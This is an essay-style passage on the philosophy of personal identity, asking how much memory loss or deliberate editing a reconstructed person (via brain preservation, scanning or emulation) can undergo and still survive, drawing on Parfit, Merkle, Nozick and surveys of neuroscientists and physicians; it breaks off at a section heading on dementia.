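# Imperfect and Edited Reconstruction of Persons: How Much Change Counts as Death

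## Rebuilding a person with losses or changes

In the philosophy of personal identity, the problem of imperfect reconstruction concerns people who are rebuilt from a preserved brain, a scan or other records but don't exactly match the originals. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone could survive even an exact reconstruction, usually through stories about teleporters, and they still disagree. Imperfect reconstruction also raises the question of how much loss or change a person can survive.

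Nobody can yet rebuild a human being. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the method that many people expect to work first, which is to freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. Much information may be lost at death, before the freezing starts, and nobody knew when Chalmers wrote whether what remains would be enough.

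In one hypothetical case, a translator dies at sixty and a company freezes her brain. Long afterwards, a rebuilder (a person, a firm or a machine) slices and records the brain, then uses the record to build a working one in a new body. The woman who wakes up knows her name, asks after her sister and wants to finish the book she was translating. But ice damage destroyed nearly all her memories from two years in her forties. Her memories of her wedding are partly guesswork, because the rebuilder found only fragments in the tissue and completed them from photographs and her sister's letters. She is also calmer than she used to be. The record showed her quick temper accurately, but the rebuilder left it out because it preferred her without it.

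The missing two years are a loss, and a reconstruction with unchosen gaps or errors like this is a lossy reconstruction. The calm is an edit, a difference between the original and the rebuilt person that the rebuilder chose to make. Here "the original" means the translator as she was before the freezing, and "the rebuilt person" means whoever wakes up, whether or not they are the same individual. The wedding is a case of gap-filling, which is harder to classify because the rebuilder did not choose the damage but did choose what to put there. A rebuilder who guesses a happier wedding than the letters support has started editing.

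A correct guess about someone's past may not give them a memory of it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a climber who falls and is unconscious for a while. A companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but Parfit denies that this is a memory, because it comes from the companion's report and not from the hearing. The translator's apparent memory of her wedding likewise doesn't come from her experience of it, so she may be right about every detail and still not remember the wedding in the ordinary sense of the word.

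On the strictest of the three psychological accounts that Parfit sets out, whether an edit preserves continuity also depends on its cause. A person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the change comes from ageing, experience or the person's own efforts, but not if the radical change is unwanted and comes from direct tampering with the brain. A softer temper may be too small a change to count as radical, but it would have raised no question if it had come with age. Parfit himself thought that an unusual cause takes away nothing worth caring about.

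### One individual, or two who are alike

Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* separates exact likeness from numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, while a ball that someone paints red is still the same ball, though it is no longer like its former self. People don't separate the two in ordinary speech. After a week with the calmer woman, the sister might say that she is not the same person any more. As families usually mean it, this remark implies that the translator is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that someone can only become "a different person" in this sense by continuing to exist and changing.

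Someone can also be just like a person without being that person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If a killer destroys Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead, even though the twin's survival might be some consolation.

Changes in what someone is like may affect whether she still exists, because some things do not survive certain changes. In Parfit's example, a caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly, but a self-portrait does not survive if the artist repaints it into a portrait of his father, even though the two pictures look far more alike than the two insects do. The size of a change is therefore not enough to show whether a person has died. How much change a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is, and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a person is.

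A further distinction is between survival and what matters in survival. Whether the translator survived is a question about numerical identity. People care about their own futures in a special way, and what matters in survival is whatever gave her, before she died, a reason to care in that way about the woman who would wake up. Most people assume that she should care in that way if and only if the woman will be her.

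The main reason to doubt that identity is what matters in survival is a thought experiment about division. Surgeons move each half of a person's brain into a different body, and each recipient wakes with her memories and character. The recipients are two people, so they cannot both be numerically identical to her, and nothing favours one over the other. Many philosophers conclude that she is neither. Yet on a psychological account she would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and it is hard to see how a second success could make the outcome as bad as death. Parfit's answer is that she loses nothing important, because the relation she had reason to want was a psychological one to a future person, and she has that relation to two people. *Personal identity* (Parfit, 1971) argues that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree.

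Parfit also argued more generally that if being the same person just consists in certain facts about bodies and minds, then any importance it has must lie in those facts, and whether the words "same person" apply is a fact about language. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that the lower-level facts may instead matter because together they make up someone's being alive. Parfit thought this reply gave words priority over reality. If Johnston is right, the translator needed to know whether the rebuilt person would be her before she could say what the procedure was worth to her. On Parfit's view, she only needed to ask what would carry over.

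### The assumption that an exact copy would do

Asking how much loss is too much assumes that a perfect reconstruction, with every memory in place and no edits, would preserve the person or at least give her what matters. That is far from settled. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that included a question about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Those who held a psychological view of identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

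One argument against the assumption starts from a scanner that makes a digital copy of Dave without harming his brain. The copy is surely not Dave, since Dave himself walks away from the scanner. Destroying Dave's brain would not change the copy, so it is unclear why that would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to treat the harmless scan as a division, in which Dave survives twice over in the sense that matters. Another reply is that Dave is whichever candidate continues him most closely, but this has the odd result that whether the copy is Dave depends on what happened to someone else's body. Chalmers leaned towards the view that Dave would survive a destructive scan, but said he would still hesitate to undergo one.

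An argument on the other side depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the rebuilt person matches the original in the respects that matter. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011) describes a case in which aliens tell you that within twelve hours a stroke will take many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a replica of you that is exact except for repaired arteries. Only one of the two bodies may live. You are to choose selfishly, and you would rather live with the effects of the stroke than die. Most people Walker asked chose the replica, and Walker infers that they must expect to survive as the replica.

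The poll was informal, and most of Walker's students and friends also said they would refuse an ordinary teleporter trip, which Walker attributes to fear of the unknown. The inference is also questionable, because someone who agreed with Parfit could choose the replica for what it preserves without believing it would be her. Still, the case suggests that people will give up the original body when keeping it means a bad enough loss of mind. Walker concludes only that copying preserves the person as a type, roughly as a reprint preserves a novel, but not the particular individual.

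Several groups reject the assumption outright, and the question about loss looks different to each of them.

- Some hold that a person is a living body, a human organism. The translator's new body is a new organism, so she is dead however good the record was. Had doctors instead thawed and revived her old body, she could have woken with no memories at all and still been herself. Her survival would turn on biological life.
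- Others hold that a person goes where her particular brain goes. On the version that Parfit states, enough of the brain must continue to exist to be the brain of a living person. A scan carries over none of it. For a repaired brain there is still a question of amount, but it concerns tissue, and memories enter only so far as they depend on the tissue.
- For those who believe that a person is a soul, the question about amount disappears. A soul, as philosophers usually conceive it, is either there or not. Gaps in a record do not diminish it, and a flawless record does not guarantee it.

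Others accept some kinds of replacement but reject scanning. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that someone might survive the slow replacement of her neurons by artificial ones but would not survive a scan followed by a rebuild, because a lasting object must, to a sufficient degree, cause its own later states from within. Weber says that if restorers gathered all the original matter of a crumbled Michelangelo statue and arranged it exactly as before, they would have made a replica. The translator fails this test because of the method, so a better scan would not help her.

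*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021) argues that a person could survive scanning only if she were information. A novel survives if someone scans the pages and burns the paper, but a painting does not, because at most an image of it is left. Goldwater argues that the leading theories of personal identity, including the memory theory that descends from John Locke, all treat persons more like paintings. If that is right, anyone who expects to survive a scan needs an account of persons as something like texts. On such an account, it would be natural to ask how many errors a person could survive, as one might ask how many misprints a book can contain and still be the same book.

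### Ordinary forgetting

Most of the discussion among people who do accept the assumption uses two terms from Parfit. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between someone at one time and someone at another, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that leads to an act, or a belief or trait that persists. It comes in degrees, since there may be thousands of these links or only one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. It can join an old woman to a childhood she has completely forgotten, as long as each stretch of her life connects strongly to the next.

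The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* illustrates the difference with an example from Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the officer remembered stealing fruit as a boy, but the general has no memory of the theft. The general is continuous with the boy even though no direct memory connects them.

In a long life, change can spread over decades, as it did between the boy and the general. In a reconstruction, it happens in a single step between the translator's last day and the rebuilt person's first, so the chain holds at that point only if the two are strongly connected. Parfit proposed a rough figure for how much connection is enough.

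The threshold, the level of fidelity below which the original has not survived, cannot be 100 percent. When Parfit wrote about the subject, he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, and he had few memories of any given day twenty years earlier. Neurons die throughout life, and tempers improve or get worse. If any difference between the original and the rebuilt person meant death, and the same rule applied to everyone, people would die daily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people believe that even someone with dementia is the same individual as the healthy adult of years before. To agree with them, a defender of the psychological account has to set the threshold very low.

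It is less clear how much this helps the translator. Twenty years of forgetting may remove more than the ice did, but it does so slowly and by the normal causes. Weber points out that nearly everyone thinks a tree or a car survives having its parts replaced gradually, but not having them all replaced at once. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, whom Weber is answering, maintain that the rate makes no difference to whether a person survives. Unless they are right or nearly right, ordinary forgetting shows that a person can survive large changes that happen slowly, but not that a person can survive them all at once.

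### Death, loss and wrong

Three questions about the translator are easy to run together: whether she died, how much of her was lost, and whether anyone wronged her.

Whether she died permanently when her brain stopped is a question about numerical identity, and it may lack an answer. Parfit gives the example of a club that stops meeting and starts again years later under the same name and rules. If no rule of the club covers the case, it may be neither true nor false that this is the same club, even if we know everything its members did. Parfit thought that some questions about the survival of persons are indeterminate in this way. How much she lost is a matter of degree, and this can largely be answered without deciding whether she died, because two years of her memories are missing on any theory of persons.

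Whether anyone wronged the translator depends on further facts, including what she had asked for and what else the rebuilder could have done. The missing years are the largest difference in the case and may be nobody's fault, but the smaller change in her temper was entirely avoidable. If she survived, the rebuilder altered her character without asking her. If she did not survive, her own temper was never changed, and the rebuilder made a new, even-tempered woman who had no earlier temper to lose. The original's complaint, if the dead can have one, would then be that someone used the record of her life to make a person she had not agreed to.

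## Measuring how much of a person has been kept

A rebuilder who wants to report how much of the translator the freezing preserved has to decide what to measure. One option is the physical structure of her brain, meaning its neurons, synapses and molecules and how they are arranged. Another is the psychological information in that structure, meaning her memories, abilities and personality. The rebuilder could also compare the rebuilt person's behaviour with the original's, without examining the brain.

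These measures can give different results. Ice can break a woman's brain tissue apart without destroying any of her memories, as long as the fragments still show how they fitted together. An actor who had studied her diaries might pass for her with a stranger for an evening without having any of her memories.

### What nobody could recover

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It needs a definition of death that does not change whenever medicine improves. *Information-Theoretic Death*, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, defines someone as dead only if the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. Merkle (1994) compares a person to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The machine stops working, but the pattern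 of magnetisation on its disk remains, and with enough effort an engineer could restore everything. Cremation, by contrast, leaves nothing from which to recover the person.

Information-theoretic death can come much later than death in the ordinary senses. If a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, a doctor may pronounce them dead when their heart stops, even though resuscitation would have worked. By Merkle's definition, that patient is not dead yet.

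The words "in principle" are a weak point in the definition. In *Less Dead*, a 2026 post, the founder of the brain-preservation company Nectome grants that no physical process truly destroys information. If so, even cremation only scatters it, and the definition, taken literally, would never apply to anyone. The founder asks instead how accessible the information is and whether it is still inside the preserved body. Merkle treats irreversibility as a claim about the ultimate limits of technology, and that claim would need revising if our understanding of physics changed.

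In *The Terminus of the Self* (1994), the philosopher Max More reaches a similar view from Parfit's account of persons. He distinguishes structural continuity, in which the arrangement of the brain's parts persists, from functional continuity, in which the body or mind keeps working. Informational continuity requires only that enough information persists for someone to reconstruct the brain. If a machine scans a brain, destroys it and builds a new one a year later, only informational continuity holds during that year. More calls the person "deanimate" during this time, neither alive nor dead. In his view, a person dies when what he calls identity-critical information is irretrievably lost.

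That phrase improves on counting everything, since most of what a scanner could record about a brain has little to do with who someone is. But a rebuilder can't apply it without some idea of what is critical and how critical it is. According to More, the kinds of connection that matter include memories, abilities, values and projects. He asks whether memories count for more than skills, or dispositions for more than intentions, but leaves both questions open.

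Neither definition settles how much unrecoverable loss is fatal. Ice destroyed the structures behind two years of the translator's memories and spared nearly all the rest. Merkle's test classifies her individual memories well enough, with those from the two years gone and the others recoverable. (He counts inferring the most likely original structure as recovery, so some recoverable memories may involve guesswork.) But the test doesn't determine whether the translator herself is dead, because Merkle says a person is not dead if the structures are "sufficiently intact" and doesn't specify how intact is sufficient.

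Merkle discusses a study in which researchers tried to perfuse the brains of five patients with a chemical preservative within half an hour of clinical death. In two of the patients, the fine structure of the cells was excellent, and he concludes that hardly any information was lost. In another, a fluid-filled cavity had replaced about four-fifths of the brain tissue, and he remarks that preserving this patient would not have been productive. Few people would disagree, but his definition gives no reason why losing four-fifths is too much, and no way to tell whether losing two-fifths would have been.

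### How fine the record has to be

A percentage of information kept is hard to use as a measure, because the amount of information in a brain depends on the level at which someone describes it. Merkle allows 100 bits for each atom and calculates that the digital record would fill somewhat over a cubic metre of very dense memory. Describing molecules instead of atoms takes far fewer bits. For a mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy, he thinks it is enough to record its position and perhaps its size. At the level of synapses, he quotes Cherniak's rough estimate of ten trillion bits for the cortex, or a little over a terabyte, based on ten billion neurons with a thousand synapses each and one bit per synapse.

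Freezing displaces atoms throughout the brain, but it may leave most of the connections between cells identifiable. The same frozen brain could therefore score close to zero if we count atoms still in place and close to 100 percent if we count identifiable synapses. A percentage is meaningful only once someone has chosen which level of detail to measure, and that choice requires a view about which differences matter.

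One way to choose how much error to allow is to look at the errors people already live with. Cells insert about one wrong amino acid in every 10,000 when they build proteins, and Merkle argues that a restorer may neglect errors of that size. Sandberg and Bostrom apply a similar idea to computer models of brains in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes.

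Their formal version treats the brain as a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input. The output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same input, it produces the same output within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal rule also matches f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

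No model could match a brain exactly for long. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest initial error would grow until the model and the brain diverged. But brains work despite a good deal of random noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. The model would then behave in a way that the original might have.

This tolerance is very cautious, since nobody thinks that the random fluctuation of synapses kills people. But random noise largely cancels out across many cells, whereas a scanner that measures every synapse as very slightly too weak makes errors that all go the same way. These errors could change how a whole region behaves even if each one is smaller than the noise. The standard also identifies only a range of harmless differences. The translator's two missing years fall far outside that range, but this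 doesn't show that she died.

Sandberg and Bostrom also drew up a scale of success. Its lower levels cover an inventory of the brain's parts and models that behave like a brain of the right species. A higher level, "individual brain emulation", requires the model's activity to be characteristic of one particular brain and to resemble that brain's activity more than any other's. Because this test is comparative, it is fairly easy to pass even after heavy losses. A translator who lost half her memories would probably still resemble her former self more than she resembled anyone else.

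The highest levels involve more than brain activity. One is "social role-fit emulation", which Muehlhauser (2014) singled out in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* to discuss feasibility without getting into consciousness. Another is "personal identity emulation", in which the model continues the original mind, whether or not it counts as numerically the same person. The original would then have reason to care about the emulation as she cares about herself. The translator was hoping for this, but it is circular as a measure, because a rebuilder would already need to know which changes she could survive.

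The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* keeps the distinction between simulation and emulation, and adds the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that meets only the minimum requirements for an emulation. The launch post, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, defines a brain emulation as a model meant to reproduce a brain's parts and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. This definition leaves the hard decision, how much detail to include, to the modeller.

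The report also limits the term "whole brain", which researchers had used inconsistently, to models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. This rule is sensible for comparing projects, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a threshold for survival, because a model could leave out the entire hippocampus, a small structure central to much memory research, and still qualify. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using functional tests to guide the choice of what to keep. This is probably the right approach for an engineer, but someone still has to decide which functions to test.

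### Whether preserved structure holds memories

Counting synapses measures how much of the translator has been kept only if her memories are stored in synapses, or in something else that persists when brain activity stops. Some of the best evidence that memories persist in this way comes from deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, and the brain falls electrically silent. Patients routinely recover full neurological function after 30 minutes of this, according to *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). *What are memories made of?* (2025), by the same three researchers, notes that long-term memories survive the procedure, so they cannot consist of ongoing electrical activity.

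The surgical patients' brains, however, remain whole and start again as living tissue, so nobody has to read out the memories or rebuild anything. Their recovery doesn't show which structures hold memories, or whether a brain still holds them after a chemical has fixed it in place. Counting structures can also mislead. Many synapses sit on tiny protrusions called dendritic spines. On mature hippocampal neurons, these disappear in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming, so a count taken in the cold could suggest severe loss in a brain that would later remember everything.

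No experiment has settled the matter, so Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists. Between August and October 2024, 312 people responded, of whom 33 had published on the physical traces of memory and 279 had abstracts at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The survey asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in which a fixative locks the brain's molecules in place before the brain goes into cold storage. Respondents estimated the probability that an animal's brain successfully preserved this way "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median estimate was 41 percent.

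A more demanding question was whether someone could in theory use a structural map of the preserved brain to build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median estimate was 40 percent if the builders had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they also had recordings from that particular animal's cells. Many respondents evidently thought a static map might miss something individual about how a brain's cells behave.

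Answers to the first question clustered around 10 percent and around 75 percent, so the median of about 40 percent is a misleading summary of what neuroscientists think. Response rates were also low, at 12 percent for the memory specialists and 7 percent for the conference group, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to reply. The specialists were less hopeful, with a median of 30 percent against 50 percent for the conference group, but the difference could be due to chance.

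More importantly for the translator, the question was about "at least some" memories, so a brain that had kept one memory and lost the rest would count as a success. The emulation question requires more, but it also leaves out personality. Neither figure is an estimate of how much of a person would remain.

The physicians' survey was more directly about a person. In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 334 US physicians, 150 in primary care and 184 in other specialties, about a hypothetical elderly patient with a sound mind who has a cardiac arrest. A team preserves her within minutes, and imaging and biopsies show intact structure down to the synapses. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 percent that she still had "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" needed for long-term memory and personality, such that reviving her might be technologically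 possible even in the distant future.

The case stipulated that the structure was intact, so the doubts can't have been about the quality of the preservation. Some physicians may have doubted that structure is enough, and others that anyone will ever manage a revival, but the single question does not separate the two. Physicians are also not specialists in how brains store memories. Kendziorra, one of the three researchers behind both surveys, works at the European Biostasis Foundation (biostasis is another name for this kind of preservation). That is a reason for some caution, although medians of 41 and 25.5 percent would do little to promote the practice.

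Nectome is much more confident. It requires a preserved brain to be "connectomically traceable", meaning that one could trace each synapse back to its neurons in a three-dimensional map. The company reports that it can meet this standard under realistic conditions if the procedure starts within twelve minutes of death. Clients must therefore plan ahead and use medical aid in dying. Nectome believes current neuroscience implies that the method keeps all the information a revival would need.

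Nectome sells the procedure and was taking advance payments when it published these claims. It won a Brain Preservation Foundation prize in 2018 for a pig's brain, which is outside support for the quality of its structural preservation. There is much less support for the claim that a brain with traceable synapses preserves the person. Nectome's method is the same type as the one in the neuroscientists' survey, where the median respondent gave that method a 41 percent chance of keeping even some memories in decodable form. Traceability establishes which neurons connect to which. In the same survey, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, but they reached no consensus on which finer features someone would have to measure.

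*Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation*, a post by a researcher at Oregon Brain Preservation, is more cautious. It describes the available methods as reasonable but calls every current option for human brains experimental. The post appeared before Nectome announced its new protocol, but the central uncertainty remains, since nobody has revived a preserved person.

### Judging by behaviour

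Behaviour is easier to observe than memory traces, and families will rely on it whatever the experts say. But very different minds can produce the same behaviour for a while. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates this with a model built from someone's diary. A diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

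Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, regards an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024) as the strongest evidence on how closely a model can match a particular person. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent of each person from the interview. The agents answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes, and the researchers compared their answers with the real people's. The agents scored 85 percent, while agents built only from demographic facts about each person scored about 70 percent.

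The 85 percent score adjusts for people's own inconsistency. Participants answered the questions again two weeks later and changed some of their answers, so the score divides the agent's agreement with a person by that person's agreement with their own earlier answers. If someone repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the agent matches 68, the agent's score is 68/80, or 85 percent, rather than 68 percent.

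The division is needed because even a perfect copy would not always agree with the original. Suppose the translator is torn about a question and has a 90 percent chance of answering yes on any given day. Her answers on two separate days will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An exact duplicate, torn in the same way, would also match her earlier answer 82 percent of the time, and no improvement in technology could raise that rate while keeping the copy faithful.

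However, an unfaithful copy could score higher by lacking her doubts. An agent that always answered yes would match her 90 percent of the time, which gives a score of about 110 percent after the division. This kind of scoring can therefore favour a rebuilt person who is steadier than the original, and a rebuilder aiming for a high score would have a reason to remove her ambivalence.

Brunet proposes comparing the whole range of answers that a person might give, and how likely each one is given her history and situation. Nobody can predict every answer, just as nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, but the overall pattern is predictable, like the climate, and a good copy should match it. The agent that always says yes fails this test. The measure is better in theory but much harder to use, because the translator lived only one life and nobody can observe what else she might have done.

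Behavioural scores also depend on who is judging. Brunet defines a score of 1 − |2a − 1|, where a is the fraction of the time a judge correctly tells the copy from the original. A judge who can only guess is right half the time, and the copy scores 1. If the judge is right three-quarters of the time, the copy scores 0.5. The rebuilt translator might get a perfect score from her bank and a very low one from her sister.

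Another recent test measured how well a language model could pass for a person in a short conversation, without imitating anyone in particular. Judges chatted with a human and with GPT-4.5, and when the model was playing a persona, they took it for the human more than 70 percent of the time. As of July 2026, Brunet knew of no study in which judges had dealt with a copy of a particular person over weeks or months, which is how the translator's sister would come to know the woman who woke up.

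### Two losses of the same size

Suppose the information in the translator's brain is divided into 100 blocks with the same number of bits, and the company could have rebuilt her in either of two ways. Each reconstruction loses one block and restores the other 99 exactly. The first loses old hotel room numbers, expired passwords, bus timetables and the plots of films she didn't enjoy. The second loses her memories of her sister's face, their shared childhood and their private jokes, along with her affection for her sister, so she doesn't recognize her sister when she visits.

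Each reconstruction has kept 99 percent of the person if we count bits, and the same is true if we count synapses, provided the two blocks used the same number of them. The counting is sound, but bits measure how much information it takes to specify something, not how important it is. A random twenty-character password takes more than a hundred bits to specify, far more than the one bit needed to record whether the translator has a sister.

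Behaviour can separate the two cases, but only with the right test, and choosing that test requires first deciding what matters. A questionnaire about politics and religion would probably show no difference between them. Ten minutes with the sister would expose the second reconstruction but not the first, and a quiz on hotel rooms would do the opposite.

A rebuilder could make that decision openly by giving each block a weight. If the trivia has a weight of 0.1, the sister 20 and each of the other 98 blocks 1, the total is 118.1. The first reconstruction then keeps 99.9 percent of the weighted total and the second 83 percent. These figures are closer to how most people would judge the two cases, but the rebuilder chose the weight of 20 and did not get it from the brain scan.

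Dividing her into blocks also makes the second reconstruction seem to keep more of her than it does. An attachment of sixty years is unlikely to be confined to one block. It is part of her memories of their parents, her plans for the summer and her reasons for living where she does, so many of the surviving memories would make less sense without it.

Somebody has to set the weights, and the obvious choice is for the translator to do it before she dies. But she may not have thought to, and people are not always good judges of what they would miss. Her sister would choose different weights. If the rebuilder sets them, it can raise its own score afterward by giving little weight to whatever it failed to recover.

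## How much psychological connection survival needs

Parfit says in *Reasons and Persons* that nobody could plausibly give an exact amount of connectedness that is enough. His rough rule is that there is enough if the direct connections between someone on one day and someone on the next number at least half of those that hold "over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person". He calls this strong connectedness.

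Psychological continuity consists of chains of links this strong. On Parfit's psychological criterion, a person at one time is the same person as someone at another time if such a chain connects them, has the right kind of cause, and doesn't branch.

Suppose, for illustration, that nearly everyone has at least 10,000 direct connections to who they were the day before, each one a memory, belief, habit or other feature that has carried over. The threshold for strong connectedness is then 5,000. A company rebuilds the translator and keeps 60 percent of her 10,000 features. The rebuilt woman has 6,000 connections to the original, which is above the threshold. Over many years she picks up new memories and habits until she has 10,000 features again. When she dies, the company rebuilds her and again keeps 60 percent.

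The second rebuilt woman has 6,000 connections to the first, so she passes too. But if the losses fall evenly, she keeps only 60 percent of the 6,000 features that the first kept from the translator. That leaves 3,600, or 36 percent of the translator's original features, so she is not strongly connected to the translator. She is still continuous with the translator, because each woman is strongly connected to the one before her. If an unusual cause is acceptable, then on Parfit's criterion she is the translator. Five rebuildings of this kind would leave under 8 percent of the original features and ten would leave about 0.6 percent, but the last woman would still be continuous with the translator.

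The even spread is an assumption. If the second procedure destroyed only features the first woman had acquired since waking, all 6,000 of the original's features would survive. If it destroyed only features that came from the original, only 2,000 would survive. Two procedures that each score 60 percent could therefore leave anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of the original's features.

The years between the two procedures also matter, because Parfit's threshold is half the number of connections in an ordinary life, regardless of how many this person had. If the company had frozen the first rebuilt woman on the day she woke, with her gaps unfilled, she would have had only 6,000 features. Keeping 60 percent would have carried over 3,600, which is below the threshold of 5,000, so the chain would have broken at the second link.

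This makes the rule easy to exploit. A single reconstruction that keeps 36 percent of the translator's features falls well short of half. But a rebuilder could first make a woman with 60 percent of them, fill the gaps with invented features, let her live for a day, and then rebuild her at 60 percent. The result has the same 3,600 features of the original, but is now linked to her by a chain in which each step keeps more than half. If the woman in the middle lives for twenty years, those years plausibly make a difference, because her later character grows out of her earlier one. It is much harder to believe that a single day could make the difference between death and survival.

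### Half of what

Parfit gives no reason for choosing half over two-fifths or two-thirds. One possible reason is that someone made by merging two people with nothing in common could not get more than half of her features from each. A threshold just above half would stop her from counting as the continuation of both. That threshold would not exclude copies, since two copies can each have every feature of the original. Parfit excludes those with his separate condition against branching.

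It is also unclear whether strong connectedness requires half. Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* treats half as the minimum, but Parfit claims only that half is enough. He does treat much smaller numbers as too few, as when he denies that he is strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. On Suikkanen's reading, a woman rebuilt at 45 percent is not strongly connected to the original, while Parfit's wording leaves her case open. I think treating half as sufficient but not necessary fits Parfit better, given his view that some questions about survival have no answer.

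A fixed threshold of 5,000 connections gives odd results at the extremes. Someone with 20,000 could lose three-quarters of them and still meet it, while someone with 6,000 could lose only a sixth. A man with very severe memory loss may have fewer than 5,000 from one ordinary day to the next, so if the threshold is a requirement for survival, he doesn't survive an uneventful night. A defender of the rule could instead require people to keep half of their own usual number. Someone with 400 connections would then survive a reconstruction that kept 200, which seems right if she was still the same person at 400.

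### Counting connections

All of this assumes that psychological connections can be counted. Parfit admits in a footnote that there are many ways to count them and that some kinds should have more weight than others. He would give more weight to distinctive connections than to ones many people share, such as remembering how to speak English. In another note he says that memories of how to walk or run should not count at all.

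The result depends heavily on how we count connections, as the translator's languages show. If she knows 40,000 words in each of two languages and each word counts as a connection, her vocabulary alone gives her 80,000, and a reconstruction that preserved only her vocabulary would have enough connections to count as survival. If each language counts as a single ability, the two languages give her only two connections. Giving extra weight to distinctive features helps only a little, because a feature can be both distinctive and trivial, as her expired passwords were.

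Connections also depend on one another. Her plan to finish the book depends on her love of its author, so a reconstruction that loses the love will probably lose the plan too, and it is unclear whether that counts as one loss or two. In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self* (2014), Max More holds that projects are built out of values. To avoid counting the values twice, he counts only what a project adds to them. If the love of the author is worth 10 points and the love and the plan together are worth 15, the plan counts for 5.

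Subtraction works well when one trait depends on another but not the reverse. But More also thinks that abilities, dispositions, beliefs and values shape each other in both directions. People come to want to do what they are good at, and get better at what they want to do. If two traits are each worth little without the other, most of the credit goes to whichever one we count second. How we divide the credit doesn't affect an intact person's total, but it does affect a damaged person's score.

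A match between the original and the rebuilt person isn't always a connection. More imagines Sarah, who intends to read all of Aristotle and then gives up the idea. A fanatic hears of this, imprisons her and forces her to read it all. Her old intention helped cause the reading, but only through the fanatic, and More denies that this connects her to her earlier self. Similarly, if the rebuilt translator finishes the book, that is a connection if she does it because she still wants to, but not if the wish was lost and the rebuilder talked her into it because the record mentioned it.

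### Closest and close enough

Robert Nozick gives a different kind of test in *Personal Identity through Time* (1981). On his view, the translator at a later time is whoever is her closest continuer, and a continuer's features must be caused by hers. If molecules elsewhere in the universe happened to form an exact duplicate of her at the moment she died, the duplicate would not continue her.

A continuer has to be close enough, as well as the closest. Suppose a rebuilder can recover only the translator's laugh and her taste in tea from her brain, and invents everything else. The woman who wakes up may be the translator's closest continuer, because there are no other candidates, but the translator may still be dead. Nozick says that how close a continuer must be depends on the kind of thing it is, and he gives no figure.

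His examples don't show how much memory or character he could lose and still survive. He thinks that he would survive the transfer of his brain into a new body, and that he could survive the transfer of his brain's patterns into a blank brain. In both cases his whole psychology is preserved and only his body changes, so the examples test only how much bodily continuity he needs.

The result also depends on whether there is a closer candidate. Suppose the company has two scans of the translator, one good enough to keep 90 percent of her and the other 60 percent. A woman woken from the 60 percent scan might be the translator if she is the only one woken, but she cannot be if the company also wakes a woman from the 90 percent scan. Nozick also considers a stricter version, on which the closest candidate must be closer than any other by a clear margin. With scans of 90 and 88 percent, neither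 woman would then be the translator, although either might have been if she had woken alone.

People seem to think about identity roughly as Nozick's account describes. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked participants to imagine that a machine had duplicated them. Participants were more likely to identify with the copy if the original died, and those who had switched to the copy tended to switch back if the original came back to life. This supports Nozick's account as a description of how people judge identity, but it is weaker evidence that identity itself depends on competition between candidates.

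Nozick lets the person's own view of what matters help set the weights that determine closeness. The translator could then decide that losing her sister is worse than losing her languages. But the rebuilt woman may have other priorities. If she cares nothing for the sister, she may be close enough by her own priorities but not by the original's. Using the original's priorities is safer, because otherwise a rebuilder could make someone count as close enough by changing what she cares about.

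### A low threshold for dementia

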